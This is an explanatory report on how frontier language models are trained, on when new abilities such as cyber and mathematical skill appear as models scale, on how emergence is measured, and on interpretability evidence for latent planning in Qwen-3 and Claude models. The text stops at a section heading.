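# New capabilities at frontier training scales and when to plan for their safety

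## How a frontier model is trained, and when its abilities become known

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce more tokens in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved them largely by training each generation with more computation and data than the last, and the larger models have repeatedly turned out to have abilities that the smaller ones lacked. Some of these abilities, for instance in cybersecurity, are dangerous if misused, so a developer who wants safeguards ready in time has to plan them before the model exists.

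Training scale means the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that go into training a model. Engineers count the computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Training computation grew roughly a hundredfold with each early GPT release, but OpenAI chose a smaller increase for GPT-5. Continuing the pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP, and based on estimates from Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, such a run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

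### Trial runs and the loss

Frontier developers publish little about how they build their models, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), along with their training data, logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training). The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. It is not a frontier model. Its pretraining took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, which is several hundred times less than the run OpenAI passed up. But it went through the same broad sequence that larger developers describe, and outsiders can inspect each stage.

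Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, uses most of the computation, so the K2 Team settled its main choices beforehand with small experiments. The team fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) across several model sizes, and chose the mixture of training text based on predicted benchmark scores for a full-size model. At this point, developers can still change almost anything at little expense, including the decision to go ahead.

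The developer knows very little yet about what the finished model will be able to do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a smaller, open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: trial models can score no better than chance on some tasks, and on others the differences between them are hard to tell from noise. The Olmo team pooled related tasks, used proxy measures suited to small models and dropped some of the noisiest tests. These methods help a developer choose between two data mixtures, but they don't show whether the full model will be able to write working exploits.

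A trial model does yield one number that developers can plan by, its loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on data kept out of its training; lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came in position i, given all the tokens before it. Take the four tokens "the kettle is boiling", and suppose a model assigned them probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22. They add up to about 4.6, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.15. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 3.16: on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens.

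Developers usually keep their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test data is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss on it was about 0.99, GPT-4's was about 0.91, and those of OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. If the losses use natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty about the next token has fallen from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.2. The figures are mainly useful for comparing models from the same developer, since other developers use different test data, training text and ways of splitting text into tokens.

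### What a developer can forecast

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, were the first to state clearly that before a training run, developers can predict a model's loss well but many of its specific abilities poorly. The planning problem arises from this difference.

Loss falls with scale along a power law. If the developer increases computation, data and parameters together in the right proportions, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by roughly the same fraction, and measurements stay close to this trend over several orders of magnitude. The loss can't fall forever, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. A developer can therefore train several small models and extrapolate from their losses to predict the loss of a larger one before training it. If a larger model does no better than a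 smaller one, the departure from the trend suggests a bug, and engineers look for one. Recent training runs show the same regularity. When the K2 Team trained four models, nearly tenfold apart in size, on the same 22 trillion tokens with matched settings, their loss curves almost coincided after normalization.

Some abilities instead improved abruptly as models grew. Ganguli and colleagues pointed to three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where every model under 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In the researchers' experience, such jumps occurred on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

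Their explanation is that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change fast while the average barely changes. They compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a given day. As an invented example, suppose that one token in ten thousand of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, going from failing at addition to mostly succeeding. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice next to the gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test text also mixes many kinds of writing, a point that Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues made in *Paloma* (2023) about the standard practice of reporting one perplexity for one large body of data.

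An emergent capability is an ability that is absent or unmeasurable in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not foreseen from the smaller ones. This is close to the definition Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell quote and criticize that definition in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). Following the word's use in complexity science, they would reserve it for cases where a network forms a new and simpler internal representation of its task, and they find that few of the claims about language models qualify. The looser definition is the useful one for planning, because safeguards for an unforeseen ability will be late whether or not the network formed a new representation. Researchers also dispute how many of the jumps in ability were sudden and how many only appeared so because of how they were scored.

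### The full pretraining run

A developer has fewer options once the full run starts. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, and changed the data mixture once partway through. It then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a stage it calls mid-training. During this stage, the team increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 and added examples of models carrying out multi-step tasks with tools.

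During a training run, the developer can change the data or stop, but changing the model's size or architecture means starting again. Restarting takes substantial time and money even at modest scale. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, on a cluster that grew to 1,024 chips. The full 56 days would cost about $2.75 million at market rates, excluding the research that produced the training recipe.

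During these weeks, the developer's engineers watch the loss continuously and can test any checkpoint they save; the K2 Team released 68 checkpoints from its largest model. But a half-trained model without post-training is awkward to test, and the loss doesn't show which abilities the model has. Pachocki matches OpenAI's losses with what its models could do: fluent conversation at about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and below 0.8 what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He drew up the list afterwards, and he says explicitly that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. He expects more capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he also wrote that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

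### Post-training and elicitation

Post-training is further training that shapes what a pretrained model does. The K2 Team made five copies of its model and trained each by reinforcement learning in one field: search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions (including declining to answer). Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, a program scored the outcome, and the training made successful behaviour more likely. Merging the five copies into one model took a few minutes. The team then tested the merged model, found remaining gaps, and closed those it could by fine-tuning on worked demonstrations. The whole process took 13.3 days.

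Changes during post-training are again quick to make, at least compared with another pretraining run. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings and still finished in about nine days. Abilities can also change a lot while the pretraining loss barely moves, so tracking only the loss can miss most of the progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity on OpenAI's own graph. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. Pachocki concedes, in a passage that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

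Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It matters because a model can score low either because it lacks an ability or because the test failed to bring that ability out. One of the gaps the K2 Team found after merging was unfamiliarity with the formats of some agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, which someone else could quickly fix. Testers assessing the risk of misuse therefore have to try as hard as a misuser would. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI confirmed that the default version stayed below its "High" capability level for biological, chemical and cyber risk. It then fine-tuned the model adversarially to see whether an attacker could raise it to that level. The company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model still did not reach it.

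### Internal use and release

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often comes before release and sometimes replaces it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a December 2024 report that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to generate training data and feedback for a smaller one. This account is second-hand, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's recent figures also include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The most capable existing model may therefore be one that no outsider has used.

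Staff learn things in this period that no benchmark had shown. The Free Press Journal recounts that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when, after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. The company noticed the change because somebody had kept giving the models these problems.

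An ability can go unnoticed for much longer if nobody tests for it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this by asking their 52-billion-parameter language model to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task it wasn't trained for and one they thought no language model should perform. Working from short descriptions of the defendants, the model was right 63% of the time and showed racial bias similar to that of COMPAS, a risk score designed for this task, which was right 66% of the time.

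After a model's release, its users discover what it can do. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, learned to steer it to any topic, which gave them use of the whole underlying model. A company that hosts its own model can still add filters, retrain it or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The K2 Team, which released everything, lists its safety check last in the development sequence, after all the training and the work on running the model efficiently. Checking safety last gives a developer the least opportunity to change the model in response to the results.

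### The planning problem

Safeguards such as misuse monitors or better security take months to build, and testing them properly requires the model they are meant for. If a safeguard takes three months and the developer starts on it when pretraining ends, then at the pace of Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon the model will be finished more than two months before the safeguard. To have the safeguard ready by the end of a run as long as GPT-4's, the developer would have to start on it at about the same time as the run, with only a loss forecast and some small models that lack the capability it is meant to address. Pachocki doubts that this gap will close by itself, since he expects AI to help with monitoring research, but probably not fast enough to match how much it could speed up pretraining.

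A developer can always hold a finished model back while the safeguards catch up. Rivals set part of the timetable, though, and waiting is much easier for a company that decided beforehand what it would wait for. The planning falls into six steps, each of which needs the results of the ones before it:

1. Find out what earlier increases in scale brought.
2. Predict what the next one may bring.
3. Estimate how much time there is before the next large run.
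4. Decide when to test.
5. Set conditions for starting the run.
6. Keep to those conditions while competitors advance.

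## Checking whether an ability appeared suddenly

Many graphs of earlier training runs show an ability that stays flat as models get larger and then rises sharply. Researchers have argued over these graphs since 2022. Some of the jumps have turned out to be artefacts of measurement, while others have remained under every metric tried so far. A planner who assumes they are all real will conclude that small models give no warning, and one who assumes they are all artefacts will trust small models too much.

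### The claim of 2022

The claim that abilities appear suddenly usually takes the form given in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper counted an ability as emergent if models did no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. It mainly tested models with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model has to handle a new case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, few-shot translation and specialized coding tasks among the examples of emergent abilities.

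The graphs plot accuracy against scale. On many tasks, accuracy stays near zero or chance for several model sizes and then climbs steeply, as it did for GPT-3 on three-digit addition. Most researchers came to define emergence by this pattern. Krakauer and colleagues cite a 2025 review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as models or data grow.

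In an appendix, Wei and colleagues had already plotted the error rate next to the loss on the correct answer for three tasks in which LaMDA, a family of Google language models, had to write out an answer. Models of up to 27 billion parameters, trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, got nearly everything wrong. But their loss improved with size, so the larger of these models were giving more probability to the right answer, which accuracy didn't show. The loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the error rate started to drop. Later researchers could use these plots to argue both for gradual progress and for a real change of pace.

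### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness came from the choice of metric. Many tests score by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has N tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p once the earlier ones are right, then

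probability of an exact match = p^N

For a ten-token answer, per-token accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of about 11%, 35% and 60%. The table adds lower and higher accuracies and a longer answer.

| Per-token accuracy | Ten-token answer entirely right | Thirty-token answer entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.1% |
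| 0.9 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the ten-token score rises by less than three points, which is barely visible on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. The smaller rise from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49 points. For longer answers, the score stays low until per-token accuracy is even higher. At a per-token accuracy of 0.9, the thirty-token score is still only about 4%.

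The same rule connects exact match to loss. If L is the average loss over the answer's N tokens, and the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, then the probability of an exact match is e^(−N × L), even if some tokens are harder than others. Per-token accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to losses of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05. So when loss falls smoothly, the exact-match score can still stay near zero for several model sizes and then rise sharply.

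A pass mark makes a small improvement look even more sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that records only whether a model's continuous score passes a threshold. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 at the threshold, however little the underlying score has changed.

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced the all-or-nothing metrics with smooth ones, the jumps they examined disappeared. Krakauer and colleagues note that this result covers only some of the abilities on Wei's list, and that other researchers have questioned how far it generalizes.

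Smooth metrics can also mislead on multiple-choice tests. In three such tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers kept improving while accuracy stayed close to chance. The loss on wrong answers improved too, because the larger models gave fewer extremely low probabilities. Suppose a small model gives the right option and a wrong one a probability of 0.001 each, and a larger model gives each of them 0.1. The loss on the right option falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the larger model still rates the two options as equally likely. A plot of that loss alone would show steady progress even though the ability to tell right from wrong answers had not improved.

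### Jumps that remain on a smooth scale

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss, regardless of model size or the number of training tokens. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics, so exact-match scoring can't fully explain it.

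They therefore call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and η standing for the threshold:

performance = f(L) if L is below η, and 0 otherwise

where f(L) rises as the loss L falls. Loss itself follows a power law in the number of parameters N, plus a floor L∞ that no model can get below:

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

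Here N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the model size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This explains how an ability can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly, but it does little to help a developer predict when that will happen. Every model whose loss is above the threshold scores 0, so these scores don't help locate η. When η is close to the floor, a small error in estimating it also causes a large error in the predicted model size. In an invented case with α = 0.3, a developer believes the threshold is 0.3 above the floor, but it is really 0.2 above. The ability then arrives in a model nearly four times as large as expected. If the two values were swapped, it would arrive in a model about a quarter of the expected size.

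A model's size alone may not determine whether it has an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared models of the same size trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters. On many tasks the models fell into two groups, those that reliably solved the task and those that failed entirely. A greater share of the seeds succeeded at larger sizes.

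This finding makes both kinds of graph harder to read. Suppose a developer trains ten models at each of three sizes, and one, five and ten of them learn a task. If each model that learns it scores 90% and the rest score 0%, the average rises steadily from 9% to 45% to 90%, although no single model scores anywhere in between 0% and 90%. A developer who trains only one model per size, as frontier developers do, could instead see a jump at either of the two larger sizes, or a success at the smallest size followed by a failure at the middle one.

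In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the point in a training run when an ability jumps. They used Pythia, a suite of small open models with 154 saved checkpoints per run, and took ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again and breaks off after 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The successful runs learned it at widely different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

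The answer is a single token, so the arithmetic of ten-token answers doesn't apply. The researchers also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token. It stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1% of training. Probability somewhat exaggerates late progress, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts the loss by as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, but only the later rise is visible on a graph of probabilities. Still, a steady improvement in loss over the whole run could not have put most of the increase in probability between two neighbouring checkpoints.

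Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the one a language model is processing. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it and changed nothing else. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. The counting task needed both a head that attended to the previous token and a head that copied from the earlier sequence. Three other tasks gave the same result, including one that requires working out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

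Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also trained small models on artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known. In one task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits add up to an odd or even number. The training loss itself fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and each drop came when the model found the three inputs for one more output bit. When the researchers biased attention towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Models given 8 input bits could learn every version of the task, but those given 32 learned almost none within 10,000 steps, except where each output depended on a single input bit or on all of them.

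Adding attention heads made learning easier on both artificial tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. If this holds for large models, a change in architecture could make an ability appear earlier or later than the model's scale suggests. The researchers call it an open question whether any of their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities, since all their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. Their results fit an older hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that only the average across skills looks smooth.

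### What would deserve the word "emergence"

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides have been arguing about the wrong property. What counts for them is a new and simpler description, not an abrupt change: an engineer can calculate the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following single molecules. They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more of the same components produces a new internal organization.
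- The system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and needs a new description afterwards.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- What it learns on some tasks lets it solve different ones.

A test score alone can't establish any of these, so researchers have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model trained only on the legal moves of the board game Othello, which appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board. This would be the right kind of compression, but another group described the supposed picture as a large bag of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues see a better candidate in a network whose test loss dropped as it acquired an internal representation of syntax. The attention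 patterns in the Pythia models are similar evidence, because when researchers changed the patterns, the ability changed too. It is less clear whether such a pattern amounts to a new and simpler description of the task.

A sudden jump also doesn't prove emergence in this sense. A program missing its final control loop starts working once a programmer adds the loop, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergence, since someone just finished the program. A sudden jump also need not be a surprise, because a team might forecast it correctly, while a gradual improvement can surprise everyone if nobody extrapolated it.

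### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

The evidence so far comes from small models or old ones. The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are the longest series from a frontier developer.

| Model | Loss | What OpenAI says came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| recent models | below 0.8 | new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
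| a recent model, unnamed | about 0.76 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

The differences look small because the loss is an average per token, but they compound over a long text. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical hundred-token passage of OpenAI's test code a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 did.

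Mowshowitz points out that the loss stayed flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data, and that the company changed its tokenizer during the period. OpenAI could largely settle the question by scoring the same models on a second, larger set of unseen text.

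Even if the curve is right, the series doesn't show that mathematical or cyber ability appeared suddenly. It has few data points, and the models differ in their post-training. "Solved an open problem" also scores a very long answer as all or nothing. Suppose a proof takes fifty steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets 90% of steps right will complete 0.5% of such proofs, at 95% it will complete 8%, and at 98% it will complete 36%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real models can find and repair some of their mistakes. But an improvement of a few percentage points in accuracy per step could have produced a run of solved problems after an upgrade.

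The flat stretch also shows a limit of Du's threshold, which applies to pretrained models. A planner who waited for the loss to cross that threshold would have missed what reasoning training added between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Choosing metrics, test items and seeds

For each dangerous ability, a planner needs both a score for complete success and a continuous score on the same test items. Harm depends on complete success, because an exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't run. The continuous score shows progress while complete success is still near zero. It can be the loss on a correct solution for written answers, or the share of steps completed for long tasks. For multiple choice, it should be the difference between the log-probabilities of the right option and the most likely wrong one, which avoids the false progress that Wei and colleagues found.

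If the continuous score also jumps, the planner has reason to take the jump seriously. As further checks, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at easy and hard items separately, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and searching for internal measures that changed before the score did. Removing the examples tests a rival explanation that Krakauer and colleagues mention, which is that larger models have become predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. Confirming this explanation would help with forecasting but wouldn't make the ability safer, because a misuser can write examples too.

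How much a score of zero shows about a model's ability depends on the number of test items. One of the multiple-choice tests in Wei's appendix had only 32 questions. If a model fails all 32 items of a test where guessing doesn't help, its true success rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 3/p items, where p is the true success rate, so about 300 items for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Multiple-choice tests also need many items. Distinguishing a model that scores 30% from one that guesses at 25% takes about 600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated attempts at the same item help measure low success rates, but they can't replace a variety of items, because a model may fail one item every time for the same reason.

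The same arithmetic applies to seeds. If an ability appears in 20% of runs at some size, three trial runs will all miss it about half the time, and ten will all miss it about 11% of the time. Ten seeds, the number in the Pythia study, is a reasonable target for models small enough that ten runs take little compute. Even if the ability appears in none of the ten, it could still appear in up to 26% of runs at that size, and the rate will probably be higher for the full model. A single success among the small runs is therefore a reason to prepare for the ability, even if the average is close to zero. At full scale the developer has only one seed, so it has to test the model that run produces.

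A planner who does all this can still be surprised by a smooth curve. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves the loss on a ten-token answer, starting from a per-token accuracy of 0.5. The success rates of five successive models are then 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. If the developer considers 10% dangerous and has tested only the first two models, their success rates look well below that threshold, but the third model exceeds it. Extrapolating the loss would have predicted the third model's 18%.

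That calculation assumes the model gets one attempt. If attempts are independent, someone who can make a hundred and recognize the one that worked, as an attacker with an exploit often can, would succeed about 9% of the time with the first model and 96% with the second. The developer should therefore measure success over as many attempts as a misuser could realistically make.

The overall pretraining loss would give even less warning. Mint reports that Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its unknown floor, while ever smaller reductions in loss bring larger leaps in ability. If he is right, progress could appear to be running out on the most dangerous part of the curve.

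## Latent planning: the model sizes at which it has been found

Benchmarks score only a model's answers, so they can't measure abilities that are ways of reaching an answer. One of these is latent planning, in which an internal representation of a word or idea causes a model to write it later and also shapes the text leading up to it. A model that completes a rhyming couplet may have chosen the rhyme before it started the line, or it may have written most of the line and then found a word that fitted. Both processes can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. They disagree about the model size at which planning begins, largely because they test for it differently.

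### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires that at some position n in the text, the model has a representation of a word or concept t that causes it to output t at a later position n + k, with k greater than 1. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation causes the model to write a context that t fits into.

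In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model has planned forward. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably did nothing to produce "is", and the model has not planned backward.

Many earlier researchers relied on weaker evidence. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes in a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text), to predict what the model would write later, and they took success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass this test, although it has nothing to plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

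Hanna and Ameisen checked a case that other researchers had counted as planning. Models were given the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would choose. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, that other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually stayed. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal, since a phrase like "small, curious" suits a fox but also most other animals.

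A probe may also succeed only because the text so far makes the future easy to guess. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes on four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters while the models wrote stories. The probes could predict the type of event, such as a change in a relationship between characters, at least four events ahead. But they clearly beat predictors that saw only the text when predicting the next event, and not when predicting later ones. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder can learn to reconstruct a future state that the model never computed.

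### The test with "a" and "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound that follows. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" needs some representation of "accountant" before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen built 458 such prompts from professions and everyday nouns, each preceded by a completed example to show the format. They tested five models from Qwen-3, Alibaba's open family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

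Next, they needed to find out which concepts were active inside the model. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token position at a time. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used transcoders, which are extra networks that learn to imitate the MLPs with parts that are easier to interpret. A transcoder takes the MLP's input h, computes a long list of feature activations z, and uses them to reconstruct the MLP's output:

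z = f(W_enc × h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec × z + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned numbers, and f turns negative values into zero. Training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input, so each feature tends to stand for one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

They then traced how features influence one another and the output to build a feature circuit. In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for this prompt, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", and these lead the model to write "an". Hanna and Ameisen call a feature a planning feature if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either makes the planned word more likely or has that word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most.

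The circuit rests on simplifications, such as treating attention patterns as fixed, so the researchers tested it by changing feature values in the model. Where a model had chosen the right article, switching off its planning features made that article less likely. Where it had chosen the wrong one, raising those features to five times their usual value made the right article much more likely. Both effects appeared almost only where the right article was "an". Models apparently don't need to plan ahead to choose "a", which is more common. Raising randomly chosen features didn't make the right article more likely.

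One rival explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". They found planning features for the number in this task too, and the model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single word.

### Results by size in Qwen-3

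A model that always answered "a" would get 77% of the article prompts right, so an overall score would hide most of the failure. Hanna and Ameisen instead report results separately for each correct answer. The table covers the rarer answers, "an" and "is".

| Parameters | Writes "an" where correct | Writes "is" where correct | Planning features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | fails | very few |
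| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly below chance | many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | more often, but not reliably | always | many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | over 80% of the time | always | many in both cases |

When given the wrong verb, the small models still produce the right number and write phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they don't fail for lack of arithmetic. They can compute the number once they reach it, but they don't use it to choose the preceding verb.

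Planning becomes reliable at 8 billion parameters on the verb task and at 14 billion on the article task. On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the largest of the five models produced "la" in less than 60% of the cases where it was correct, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen suspect this is because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have part of the mechanism. Raising the activation of their planning features fivefold drastically improved their choice of "an", so the connections from the planned word to the article must already work to some extent. However, these models often fail to activate the planning features strongly enough.

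### Rhyming couplets

Choosing an article requires planning one word ahead, while writing a couplet allows a model to plan a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets and asked them to write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel.

The model's circuits show that it usually rhymes without much planning. It writes most of the second line, and then features that mark an approaching line ending make it attend back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyme sound.

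The researchers then tried to change the rhyme by suppressing the features for its sound at the end of the first line and amplifying those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word and compared the line written under the new rhyme with the original line. The steered models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, although backward planning should have made it more likely after the new one.

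A minority of couplets did involve a feature for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while models continued simple children's stories. They counted an attempt as successful only if the target word appeared, the text stayed coherent, and the preceding words had changed to suit the target. Even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in 10% of cases, and the adapted text was typically a short phrase such as "had a recurring dream".

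Anthropic's researchers had found longer plans a year earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model of October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

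This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it doesn't show how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised in the others or their tools missed its plans. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

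### Readable plans and plans that the model uses

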